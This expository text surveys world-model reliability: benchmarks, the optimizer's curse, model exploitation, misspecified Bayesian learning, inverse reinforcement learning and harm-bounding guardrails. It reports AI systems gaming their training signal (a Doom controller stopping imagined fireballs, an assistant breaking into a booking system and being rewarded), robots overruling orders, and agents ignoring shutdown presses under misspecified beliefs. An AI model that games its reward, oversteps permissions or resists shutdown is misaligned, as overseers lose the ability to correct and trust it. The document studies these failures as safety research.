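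Other benchmarks test whether a world model can replace real-world trials. *ProWorld* (2026) compared success rates inside its model with real ones for 12 combinations of policy and task. The correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for two other models. That is good enough to rank policies, but the simulated success rates were still off. The fitted line was y = 0.82x + 10.53, where x is the real success rate in percent and y is the simulated one. A policy that succeeds 20% of the time in reality would score about 27% in the model. Before the researchers added recordings of failures to the training data, it would have scored about 34%. The model overestimates the worst policies most, which is a problem for safety tests because they have to catch those policies.

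A world model can predict a policy's success rate correctly but its types of failure incorrectly. For example, a robot may drop medicine in the simulation but hit people in the real hospital ward, and fail equally often in both. *WorldFailBench* (2026) therefore runs the same policy from the same starting point in the world model and in a reference environment, and compares the type of failure and the stage at which it occurs. It also varies the scene to find the changes that turn success into failure.

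### Telling a bad model from a bad decision rule

When a robot fails, engineers need to know whether to improve its world model or the rule that chooses actions from the model's predictions. Zhu and colleagues separate their effects by imagining the same rule with a perfect model. They attribute the loss that would remain to the rule and the change in return to the model. The model's errors can even raise the return, since they sometimes lead a poor rule to a good action by accident.

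They then prove that ordinary experience can't distinguish the two. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points and there are three routes: a corridor, a lift and a courtyard. The robot's decision rule compares only the corridor and the lift, and takes the corridor if they tie. The model predicts that every route will fail, so the two tie and the robot tries the corridor every day. The corridor is blocked, so the robot earns nothing, although the courtyard would always have worked.

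If the lift also works, the robot would have gone there with a perfect model, so the model's error accounts for the whole loss. If the lift is broken, a perfect model would have changed nothing, because the rule excludes the courtyard, so the rule accounts for the whole loss. If the lift works 40% of the time, the model's error accounts for 4 of the 10 lost points and the rule for 6. The robot's records are identical in all these cases, however many days they cover. Any method that estimates the rule's share from those records must therefore be off by at least 5 points in the worst case, which is no better than always answering 5.

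The model predicted the corridor correctly every time, so checking it against the robot's own experience would reveal no errors. It can only be wrong about actions the robot never tried. The robot can find those errors by taking the lift a few times, but not by recording more failed deliveries. In 400 pairs of small simulated worlds built on this pattern, Zhu and colleagues could identify the cause in 50.25% of cases from passive records and in 100% after enough trials of the untested action.

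### When to act on a prediction

Trying every untested action would be slow and sometimes dangerous. *Dual-Frontier* therefore asks a narrower question, whether the evidence is good enough for one particular choice. It compares a candidate action with a reference, such as whatever the agent would do without the model, and accepts the candidate only if

S − B − ξ > 0

S is the candidate's predicted advantage. B is a bound on the model's error in S, and ξ accounts for estimating S from a limited number of rollouts. Planners designed for the worst case make a similar subtraction.

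On the wet floor, the detour is the reference and the short route has a predicted advantage of 7.9 − 5 = 2.9. Let ξ be 0.3. If the predicted fall probability may be wrong by two percentage points, B is 210 × 0.02 = 4.2, so the margin is negative and the robot takes the detour. The short route still looks promising, so the comparison goes on a list of those that need more evidence. If better data reduce the possible error to one point, B falls to 2.1, the margin is 0.5, and the robot may cross. A candidate whose predicted advantage doesn't exceed ξ is put aside. An action is rejected when its benefit hasn't been established, so a rejected action isn't necessarily harmful.

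Zhu and colleagues prove that the number of real trials needed to choose between options grows with the inverse square of the margin between them, so halving the margin requires about four times as many trials. The robot would need roughly 3,000 crossings, including about 90 falls, to estimate a 3% fall probability with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, half the distance to the 2.4% threshold.

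B is hard to set. For small worlds with a known list of states, Zhu and colleagues derive it from samples of every state and action. Elsewhere they use *conformal calibration*, which sets B from the errors in past comparisons so that new errors exceed it at no more than a chosen rate. This requires new cases to resemble the old ones, so a change of floor wax could invalidate the calibration. The guarantee also caps the share of all requests in which the agent accepts a candidate that brings no benefit, rather than the share of accepted candidates that bring none. If the cap is 5% and the agent accepts a candidate in one request out of ten, up to half of the accepted candidates could bring no benefit.

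In simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, accepting every candidate with a positive predicted advantage led to harm in 5.10% of 11,520 requests. The rule reduced the harm rate to 0.30%.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the rule on language models that call software tools. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B, wrote a tool call, then Qwen-AgentWorld, the simulator of computer environments, proposed a revised call and predicted its consequences. The rules in the table differ only in when they accept the revision. The averages cover three benchmarks, and the last two columns show Llama's results on one of them, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

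| When the agent accepts the revision | Average success, Llama | Average success, Qwen | BFCL success, Llama | BFCL revisions accepted, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 63.46% | 73.95% | 69.12% | 0% |
| Always | 50.81% | 50.66% | 22.50% | 100% |
| If confidence is high | 68.70% | 72.51% | 35.12% | 99.50% |
| If repeated evaluations agree | 80.05% | 80.96% | 46.38% | 80.88% |
| If predicted risk is low | 75.60% | 76.57% | 41.62% | 82.25% |
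| *Dual-Frontier* rule | 91.62% | 92.03% | 78.12% | 55.62% |

If the results are taken at face value, the rule changes the adviser from harmful to very useful. It would raise an 8-billion-parameter model's average above GPT-6 Astra's 84.61% on the same benchmarks.

But the figures are inconsistent with the described procedure, in which every rule chooses between the same two stored calls. On BFCL, the confidence rule accepted 99.5% of the revisions, so its success rate should be within half a point of the rate for always accepting, but it is 12.6 points higher. The *Dual-Frontier* result has the same problem. Always accepting succeeded on 22.50% of requests, so at most 22.50% of the revisions were correct. The rule kept the original call on 44.38% of requests. Even if all of those calls were correct and the rule accepted every correct revision, its success rate would be only 66.9%, which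 is lower than the agent's rate without a world model. Either the rules worked with different revisions or some of the numbers are wrong, so the 91.62% is not yet good evidence for the rule.

Comparing never using the world model with always using it doesn't depend on any selection rule. Always using it lowered Llama's average score by 12.65 points. The whole loss came from BFCL, as Llama improved slightly on the other two benchmarks. Qwen's average score fell by 23.29 points, and it did worse on all three.

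## How planning and training exploit a model's errors

A planner picks the action with the highest predicted value, which may be high because the model overrates the action. If the model underrates an action, the agent doesn't take it. The errors that affect what the agent does are therefore mostly optimistic, and they are larger than the model's average error suggests. Researchers call it *model exploitation* when an agent chooses or learns actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

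### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

The underlying statistical problem is older than learned world models. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option tends to turn out worse than estimated.

Suppose all options are truly worth 0, and the estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85 among three options, 1.54 among ten, and about 3.2 among 1,000. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the general formula, in which the highest of n estimates is below v with probability F(v)ⁿ, where F(v) is the probability that a single estimate is below v. With only four possible actions at each of five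 steps, a planner has 1,024 sequences to choose from.

If the errors in the hospital robot's model have a standard deviation of 4 points, its estimates are off by 3.2 points on average, but the best-looking of 1,000 worthless plans has an estimated value of about 13. The robot will choose that plan over a detour that reliably earns 5.

The result doesn't depend on the options being equally good. Let V be an option's estimate and μ its true value. If i is the option that looks best and j is the one that is best, then

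Vᵢ − μᵢ ≥ Vᵢ − μⱼ ≥ Vⱼ − μⱼ

The first step holds because μⱼ is the highest true value, and the second because Vᵢ is the highest estimate. The right-hand side is zero on average, so the left-hand side, the overestimate of the chosen option, can't be negative on average.

The overestimate shrinks when the options differ clearly. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, an analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a simulation error that had led the original article to give 0.22. The overestimate also shrinks when the options share errors. Two plans that differ only in their last step rely on mostly the same predictions, so 1,024 plans behave like fewer independent options.

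If all estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, and only the expectation is too high. World models are rarely in this position, because they know some actions far better than others. The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to combine each estimate with a prior belief, which pulls noisy estimates further toward the prior. Suppose routes are typically worth 0, give or take 4 points. A familiar route has an estimate of 5 with a standard error of 2, and an untried shortcut has an estimate of 9 with a standard error of 8. The corrected values are

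5 × 16/(16 + 4) = 4 and 9 × 16/(16 + 64) = 1.8

so the robot should take the familiar route. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply these probabilities. For a learned model the standard error is the hard part, because a model that has never been on the shortcut may also be wrong about how uncertain it is.

Training a policy on rollouts can do more damage than picking from a list, because a trained model repeats the same error whenever the same situation comes up, while the errors in Smith and Winkler's examples are random draws. Each update can move the policy further toward exploiting such an error, and after thousands of updates the policy may depend on it.

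### The monsters that stopped shooting

The best-known case comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper. Their agent played a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved at an average score of 750.

The researchers recorded 10,000 games played with random moves and trained a world model on them to predict the next compressed image and whether the player dies. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters inside this model, using an evolutionary algorithm that kept the variants that survived longest.

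In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing. Even when a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the controller could find this trick. Its movements led to states far from the recorded random play, where the model was unreliable, and it received the model's internal memory as input, which is like letting a player read the game engine's variables. DreamerV3's actor also receives its model's memory.

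To counter this, the researchers made the model more random by raising its *temperature*, which controls how widely it samples from its predicted distribution. A trick that works at one moment may then fail at the next. The researchers trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
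|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random moves | – | 210 ± 108 |

The two controllers that scored almost perfectly inside the model did slightly worse in the real game than random moves. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, so the controller scored higher in the game than in training. At 1.30, the average real-game score fell, though scores also varied less.

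At a temperature of 0.10, the imagined monsters never fired whatever the player did, because the model always sampled the most likely future and a new fireball was never the most likely. With no fireballs to avoid, the controller didn't need tricks to survive. Higher temperatures therefore improved results both by bringing back the fireballs and by making the tricks unreliable. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a second paper on the experiment, also credits the higher temperature with preventing exploitation.

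The researchers also needed the real game to find the right temperature, because they would have chosen 0.10 if they had relied on the imagined scores alone. A hospital that can't let its robot crash a few hundred times has no equally direct way to choose a temperature.

### Short rollouts from real states

Another remedy is to keep rollouts in the model short, so that errors have little time to compound. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO) in *When to Trust Your Model*. MBPO starts from a state the agent really visited, runs the current policy in the model for k steps, and stores the result as training data. It repeats this from other real states, using many short rollouts instead of a few long ones. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, such training often uses 5 to 20 times as many imagined steps as real ones, but the real steps remain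 essential as a check on the model's bias.

A short rollout has a cost of its own. It starts where an older policy went, and the new policy may end up somewhere else. Janner and colleagues express the trade-off as a limit on how far the true return can fall below the estimated one. Their limit simplifies to

(2R/(1 − γ)) · (γᵏ·ε_π/(1 − γ) + k·ε_m)

R is the largest reward and γ the discount factor. ε_π measures how much the policy has changed since the agent collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error per step under the new policy. As the rollout length k grows, the first term in the brackets falls because a longer rollout reflects more of the new policy's behaviour, while the second rises because each extra step adds model error.

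With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.10 and ε_m = 0.08, the limit is lowest at k = 23. These numbers only illustrate the trade-off. The limit at k = 23 is about 1,955 times R, which guarantees nothing because no policy can earn more than 100 times R. If the model's error is as large as the change in policy, the best length is zero, so the agent shouldn't use the model.

In MBPO's experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, although the model was still fairly accurate at that length, and with 500 steps the policy could not learn effectively. On a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as the same learning method without a model did after 3 million.

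Janner and colleagues also looked for exploitation directly by comparing the trained Hopper policy's returns in the model and in the real environment. The two agreed closely. Across the other tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation would produce overestimates. MBPO used several models trained on different samples of the data and switched between them at random during a rollout, so the short rollouts may not fully explain these results.

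A model may be accurate for twenty steps in a dry corridor but for only one at a puddle, so a fixed rollout length does not suit both. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) estimates where the model is reliable and adapts the rollouts accordingly.

### Values at the edge of the data

Cutting rollouts short creates another problem when the agent learns *offline*, from a fixed set of recordings. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this problem causes failures that researchers have blamed on model errors.

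Suppose the robot's recordings cover the first 20 metres of a corridor, and each rollout lasts five steps of one metre. The robot can reach metre 25 only in the last step of a rollout. The critic learns the value of an action from the reward plus its own estimate of what follows:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′))

Metre 25 appears in this update as s′ but never as s, so the critic uses its value to update other states but never corrects it. If the untrained network values metre 25 at 40, the critic soon values metre 24 at almost 40, then metre 23, and the policy steers the robot there. Because one network produces all the values, raising those nearby can also raise the value at metre 25, and the values can then grow without limit. This can happen even if the dynamics model is perfect and correctly predicts that the robot arrives at metre 25, because no rollout continues from there.

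To test this, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned dynamics with the exact ones and changed nothing else. MOBILE, the strongest existing method in their comparison, subtracts a penalty where its model is uncertain, and with exact dynamics that penalty is zero. Their own method, RAVL, trains several critics and uses the lowest estimate, which is cautious wherever the critics had no training data. The table shows results for three of their nine simulated-robot datasets.

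| Dataset | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, exact dynamics | RAVL, learned dynamics | RAVL, exact dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

The older method performed much worse with a better model. Sims and colleagues write that existing methods "completely fail", which is too strong for HalfCheetah, but scores fell by more than 80% on five of the nine datasets. The uncertainty penalty had evidently been helping in a way nobody intended, because uncertainty is high far from the recordings, which is also where the uncorrected values lie.

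Two further results support the diagnosis. For exploited rewards to have caused the explosion in the critics' estimates, the rollouts would have had to contain rewards of around 100 million, but the rewards stayed below 10. In a simple two-dimensional world, correcting the values of only the edge states, 0.4% of all states, was enough to make learning succeed.

This diagnosis doesn't rule out model exploitation in other settings. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the dynamics models for these benchmarks are very accurate, which leaves a policy few errors to exploit. The Doom controller can't have suffered from the edge-of-reach problem, because its training used complete imagined games and no critic. An agent that keeps collecting experience can also drive to metre 25 and learn its value. But when offline training produces inflated values, a more accurate model may not help.

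### Robots and language models in learned simulators

Robot policies can exploit even newer world models that generate convincing video. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In one example, the world model shows the arm grasping an object, but the same attempt fails in reality, so training rewards a failed movement. A policy can also exploit the mistakes of the separate image classifier that decides whether an imagined attempt has succeeded.

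The team responded in three ways. It kept the first real image as a fixed reference during each rollout to stop the scene from drifting. It started some rollouts close to the decisive moment, especially where the current policy had failed, much as MBPO starts from real states. After the policy improved, the team recorded 1,000 new attempts and retrained the world model on them.

The tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, in place of the real world. Each of the three reinforcement learning methods could use 2,500 attempts in LIBERO per group of tasks. The weak policy had learned from a single demonstration and the strong one from the full set.

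| Training | Weak policy, average | Weak policy, long tasks | Strong policy, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5% | 13.8% | 88.1% |
| Plus reinforcement learning in LIBERO | 44.6% | 14.6% | 89.7% |
| Plus WMPO, an earlier world-model method | 50.9% | 13.8% | 92.4% |
| Plus WoVR | 69.5% | 35.8% | 96.0% |

WMPO helped on average but not at all on the long tasks, where errors have the most time to build up. This fits the explanation that its policy was learning from false successes, but the table doesn't prove it, because WoVR also uses a video model about four times as large. Even the weaker world model beat direct practice on average, so an exploitable simulator can still be worth using when real attempts are scarce.

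*HaWMPO* (2026) estimates how far each imagined rollout departs from reality and uses that score in training to limit the influence of false predictions. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which feeds the improved policy's attempts back into the model. A fixed simulator fails most often in the states a changed policy visits, so its accuracy on the original recordings becomes less relevant as training proceeds.

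For language-model agents, the simulated part is often a person. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trains agents on tasks such as changing a booking, with another language model playing the customer. The database is real software, and success depends on whether its final contents are correct, so an agent gains nothing by falsely claiming to have finished. But a model still generates the customer's replies, so training could reward habits that work only with that model. For example, an agent might never learn to ask clear questions if the simulated customer always understands vague ones.

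When a language model also simulates the software, even the outcome is a prediction. *EnvSimBench* (2026) measures the errors of such simulators by comparing each predicted response with a runnable program's response. This works only where such a program exists, so *EnvSimBench* calls for separate validation for environments with unwritten rules.

### When the test shares the policy's mistakes

The middle column of the Doom table shows the scores a tester would have seen by running each policy in the model that trained it. The two worst policies would have received almost perfect scores. Running more imagined games would have made those scores more precise but no more accurate.

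A separate simulator helps only if its errors are different. Wang and colleagues warn of common-mode failure, in which components that share data or internal representations fail together. Suppose the hospital uses one simulator for training and another for testing, and each omits 10% of hazards. If their gaps are unrelated, both omit the same hazard only 1% of the time. If both learned from the same recordings of dry floors, that could rise to 10%, the same as with one simulator alone.

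The optimizer's curse also applies to the test. If a hospital compares ten equally good policies in a simulator whose success rates are off by about 3 percentage points, independently for each policy, the winner will look about 4.6 points better than it is. The hospital can correct for this by retesting the winner on new evidence, such as a few supervised crossings on the real ward. Running the winner again in the same simulator would reproduce the error that made it win.

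## When none of the agent's hypotheses is true

Evidence from a real hospital ward can correct a robot's beliefs only if the robot is able to form the correct belief. Most guarantees about learning therefore assume realizability, which means that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. When this assumption fails, an agent can become more and more certain of something false, even if its data are accurate.

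### Certainty about the wrong fall rate

Suppose the hospital robot considers only two hypotheses about the shiny floor, that 1% of crossings end in a fall or that 10% do. The true rate is 3%. The robot starts with even odds and learns from a log of 1,000 supervised crossings, of which 30 ended in a fall.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by how much more probable each outcome is under one hypothesis than under the other. A fall is ten times as probable under the 10% hypothesis, so each fall divides the odds in favour of 1% by 10. Each safe crossing multiplies them by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. After the whole log, the odds in favour of 1% are

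1.1⁹⁷⁰ / 10³⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁰

With the payoffs used earlier for the wet floor, the detour is better whenever the fall rate is above about 2.4%. The robot is now practically certain that the rate is 1%, so it takes the short route, which is the worse choice. Before it learned from the log, which was accurate, it was at even odds, predicted a rate of 5.5%, and would have correctly taken the detour.

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proved that, under certain conditions, an agent's belief is eventually confined to a particular set of hypotheses, even if all of them are false. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains that later work built on this result, and that the agent learns the hypothesis closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in DreamerV3's loss. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional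 Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to very flexible models, provided that the agent initially gives enough belief to hypotheses near the closest one and that the model isn't too complex.

On the wet floor, the divergence from the truth is 0.013 for the 1% hypothesis and 0.037 for the 10% hypothesis. Each crossing therefore raises the natural logarithm of the odds in favor of the 1% hypothesis by the difference, about 0.023 on average. After 1,000 crossings the total is about 23, or odds of roughly 10¹⁰ to 1.

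The divergence doesn't depend on the payoffs, so the closest hypothesis need not be the safest one to act on. The 10% hypothesis is further from the truth but leads to the better route. The robot's belief moves toward the 1% hypothesis whenever the true rate is below about 4%. If the true rate is between 2.4% and 4%, more data makes the robot more certain of the wrong decision.

The log gives reason to doubt even the 1% hypothesis. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 30 or more falls in 1,000 crossings would be about one in five million. But Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with each other, and the log is even less likely under the 10% hypothesis. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that when every model predicts the data poorly, rescaling their probabilities to add up to one can hide the need for a new hypothesis.

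### Beliefs that never settle

Berk also showed that belief need not converge. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give a simple example in which two false hypotheses are equally far from the truth. Suppose a lift is out of order on half of all days, chosen at random, and the robot considers only two rates, 40% and 60%. Each observation multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5, so the logarithm of the odds follows a random walk. After 10,000 days, it is quite ordinary for one outcome to have occurred 100 more times than the other, which produces odds of 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. Given enough time, the robot will become almost certain of 40%, then almost certain of 60%, and keep alternating forever.

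An agent's own actions can cause similar swings. The economists Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) note in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that the actions of an agent with no true hypothesis sometimes never settle. Suppose the robot's two hypotheses are that it falls on 1% of crossings or on 10%, regardless of speed, when it actually falls on 1% of slow crossings and 8% of fast ones. While it believes in the 1% rate, it drives fast and falls often, which shifts its belief toward 10%. It then slows down and rarely falls, which shifts its belief back toward 1%, so it speeds up again. The swings continue because the robot's speed determines which hypothesis is closer to the truth, and neither hypothesis accounts for speed.

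### When Bayesian learning misses the closest hypothesis

An agent can do worse than settle on the closest false hypothesis. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) constructed cases in which standard Bayesian learning moves away from that hypothesis as data accumulate, at least for a long time.

In their simplest experiment, a coin toss determines how each data point is generated. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is noise around zero. On tails, both are exactly zero. The hypotheses are polynomial curves up to degree 50, each with the same amount of noise everywhere. They are all false because the real noise varies, but a flat line at zero is the closest to the truth and also gives the best predictions of y. Given 100 data points, standard Bayesian learning nevertheless overfits and predicts badly. It does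 very well if the noise really is constant.

This can happen because a Bayesian agent predicts with an average over its hypotheses. An average of many curves can be precise at zero and vague elsewhere, which no single curve in the model can be. The average scores so well on the exact points that its overall score is better than the flat line's, although most of the curves in it are far from the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*. In one run of their main experiment, after about 90 data points, the average was ahead of the best single hypothesis by a margin that would have had a probability below e⁻³⁰ if the model and the initial beliefs had been right.

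Their repair is to learn more slowly. The agent raises the probability of the data to a power η, the *learning rate*:

new belief ∝ old belief × (probability of the data)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the agent learns nothing. Their SafeBayes method predicts each data point from the earlier ones at several values of η and picks the value with the smallest total error. It averages the errors of single hypotheses drawn from the agent's belief, so bad hypotheses don't score well just because their mixture predicts well. In the polynomial experiment it chose an η of about 0.4. SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayesian learning when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when it was right.

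Grünwald and van Ommen describe their test case as "evilly chosen", and they did not prove that the failure persists with unlimited data. In their experiments with a limited set of models, standard learning eventually recovered. They also acknowledge in their supplementary material that SafeBayes can't handle every problem caused by misspecification.

SafeBayes wouldn't help on the wet floor, because it brings belief back to the closest hypothesis, and here the closest hypothesis is the problem. With η = 0.4, the odds after 1,000 crossings still favour the 1% hypothesis, by about 11,500 to 1 instead of 14 billion to 1.

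Jewson describes another repair, which scores hypotheses with a loss chosen for the task instead of the probability of the data. The robot could score each hypothesis by the points it would have earned on the route that is best under that hypothesis. Over the 1,000 logged crossings, the short route earned 3,700 points and the detour would have earned 5,000, so the robot's belief would shift toward the 10% hypothesis and it would take the detour. But that belief is useful only for choosing between these routes. If a manager asked how many falls to expect next year, the robot's answer would be more than three times too high. Jewson also warns that the scale of such a loss is arbitrary. Counting in tenths of a point would make the robot much more certain without any new evidence.

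An agent's certainty is unreliable even when its estimate is good. Jewson explains that under misspecification, the range an agent considers plausible contains the right value less often than it should. Suppose the robot can represent any fall rate but assumes that crossings are independent, when all ten crossings on a given day actually end the same way. Its estimate will be right on average, but the error will typically be about three times as large as the robot calculates, because 1,000 crossings contain only 100 independent results.

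### Wrong models of people

Robots can also learn what people want by watching them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour, using an assumption about how reward and behaviour are related. A common assumption is that a person chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(β·Q(a)), where Q(a) is how good the action is for that person and β is how reliably they choose better actions.

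Suppose a nurse prefers the short route to the pharmacy, but a door on it is locked all week, so she takes the long route. A robot that doesn't know about the lock considers two hypotheses, that she prefers the long route by 2 points or that she prefers the short route by 2 points. With β = 1, each trip multiplies the odds that she prefers the long route by e², or about 7.4. After five mornings the odds are 22,000 to 1, even though her trips were no evidence of her preference because she had no choice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies wrong assumptions about the options a person had. Some are harmless on average, but others lead the robot to believe the opposite of what it should.

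Skalse and Abate studied the problem more generally. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they worked out how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the size of the resulting error and concludes that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This is a mathematical result about what can happen, so it doesn't show how often robots misread people in practice. But no one has an exact model of human behaviour, and the result means we can't assume that a nearly correct one is good enough.

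Similar problems arise when people rate the behaviour of language models. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant breaks into the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees only that there is a reservation and approves. If the training procedure assumes that users know what they are approving, it will reward the break-in.

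Dragan says she used to worry that a robot told to clean a room wouldn't know to spare a house of cards. Current language models contain this kind of knowledge, but she now worries that it doesn't automatically become the goal that training optimizes. She thinks asking the model what people want is promising, but in her example, the model's answer to a moral question reversed when the prompt no longer asked for an explanation.

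### Orders and corrections the robot can't explain

A robot that has inferred someone's preferences may conclude that an order is a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) showed that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their inferred preferences can do better than one that simply follows orders. If a tired nurse sends the medicine to the wrong ward, a robot that has learned from hundreds of earlier orders could notice the mistake.

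The advantage depends on the robot's model of the nurse. Suppose the model covers delivery time and safety but not noise. If the nurse tells the robot to wait outside a room where a patient is asleep, none of its hypotheses explains the order, so it may treat it as a mistake. Milli and colleagues found that robots perform worse when they are wrong about what people care about or how rational people are. They also looked for ways to detect these errors. A robot that has seen only a few orders has little basis for overruling anyone, so if it would have disobeyed many of them, its model is probably wrong. They suggest that robots should decide intelligently when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

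The same problem becomes more serious when the order is to shut down. Some researchers hoped that an agent uncertain about human preferences would accept such an order, because the order is evidence that carrying on would be harmful. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that this reasoning can fail if the designers made a mistake in the agent's initial beliefs or in the set of reward functions it considers. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries to satisfy preferences that only the person knows.

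For example, suppose carrying on is worth 10 points if it is harmless and −200 if it is harmful, and stopping is worth 0. A person presses the stop button 99% of the time when there is harm and 1% of the time when there is none. If the robot initially gives harm a probability of 0.1%, one press raises it to 9%. Carrying on is then worth −8.9 points, so the robot stops. But if the designers left that kind of harm out of the reward function, the probability starts at zero. Bayes' rule multiplies it by some factor at each press, so it is still zero after a thousand presses, and the robot treats every press as a mistake and carries on.

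Carey argues that obeying a shutdown order should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers have verified, rather than on all of the agent's beliefs. He also describes problems with simple ways to do this.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that considers whether any of its hypotheses explains what a person is doing. The robot estimates β, the reliability in the formula above, together with the person's preferences. If someone pushes the robot in a way that makes sense under one of its hypotheses, it estimates a high β and learns from the push, but if the push makes little sense under any of them, it estimates a low β and barely changes its beliefs. An ordinary Bayesian robot with a fixed β would shift its beliefs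 toward whichever hypothesis explained the push least badly. The paper demonstrates the method on a robot arm with seven joints.

This keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but it still doesn't learn why the nurse pushed it. It would also infer a low β from a clumsy person, so it can't tell whether the push was careless or its own model lacks something. If the nurse is pushing it away from a danger it can't represent, ignoring her would be the worst response. When β is low, the robot therefore has more reason to stop and ask than to carry on as before.

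### Bounding harm with the most alarming plausible hypothesis

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a guardrail that estimates an action's probability of harm under the most alarming hypothesis that is still plausible, rather than under the agent's best guess. The guardrail rejects the action if that probability is too high.

They prove two versions of the bound. One applies when the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source. In this version, the guardrail picks the hypothesis with the largest product of current belief and predicted harm. After enough data, this hypothesis predicts at least as much harm as the true one, but the proof doesn't determine how much data is enough.

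The second version also allows for data that depend on earlier events, as a robot's own experience does. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by belief and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined belief in itself and all hypotheses ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm predicted by any of those it kept. If

α < δ · P(true hypothesis)

where P is the agent's initial belief, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true probability of harm, at any time or for any action. The proof relies on the fact that evidence rarely counts heavily against a true hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, belief in the truth never falls below δ times its initial value, so the truth always stays among the hypotheses the guardrail keeps.

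Suppose the robot gives equal initial belief to fall rates of 1%, 3% and 10%. For δ = 5%, α must be below 0.0167, so suppose it is 0.01. After 30 crossings without a fall, the average predicted rate is 2.0%, low enough for the short route. But the 10% hypothesis still has 3.6% of the belief, so the guardrail uses a rate of 10% and the robot takes the detour. After 1,000 crossings with 30 falls, only the 3% hypothesis remains plausible. The guardrail then uses 3%, which matches the observed rate and is still too high for the short route, so the robot takes the detour again.

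If the 3% hypothesis is removed, the 10% hypothesis has less than a billionth of the agent's belief after the same 1,000 crossings, so the guardrail discards it and outputs a fall rate of 1%. It then approves the short route, although the true rate is 3%. The proof still holds, but it doesn't apply here because it requires the true hypothesis to have some initial belief. Without that, the condition becomes α < 0, which no usable value satisfies. With few data, the guardrail might still protect the robot because a false but alarming hypothesis remains plausible, but more evidence removes that protection.

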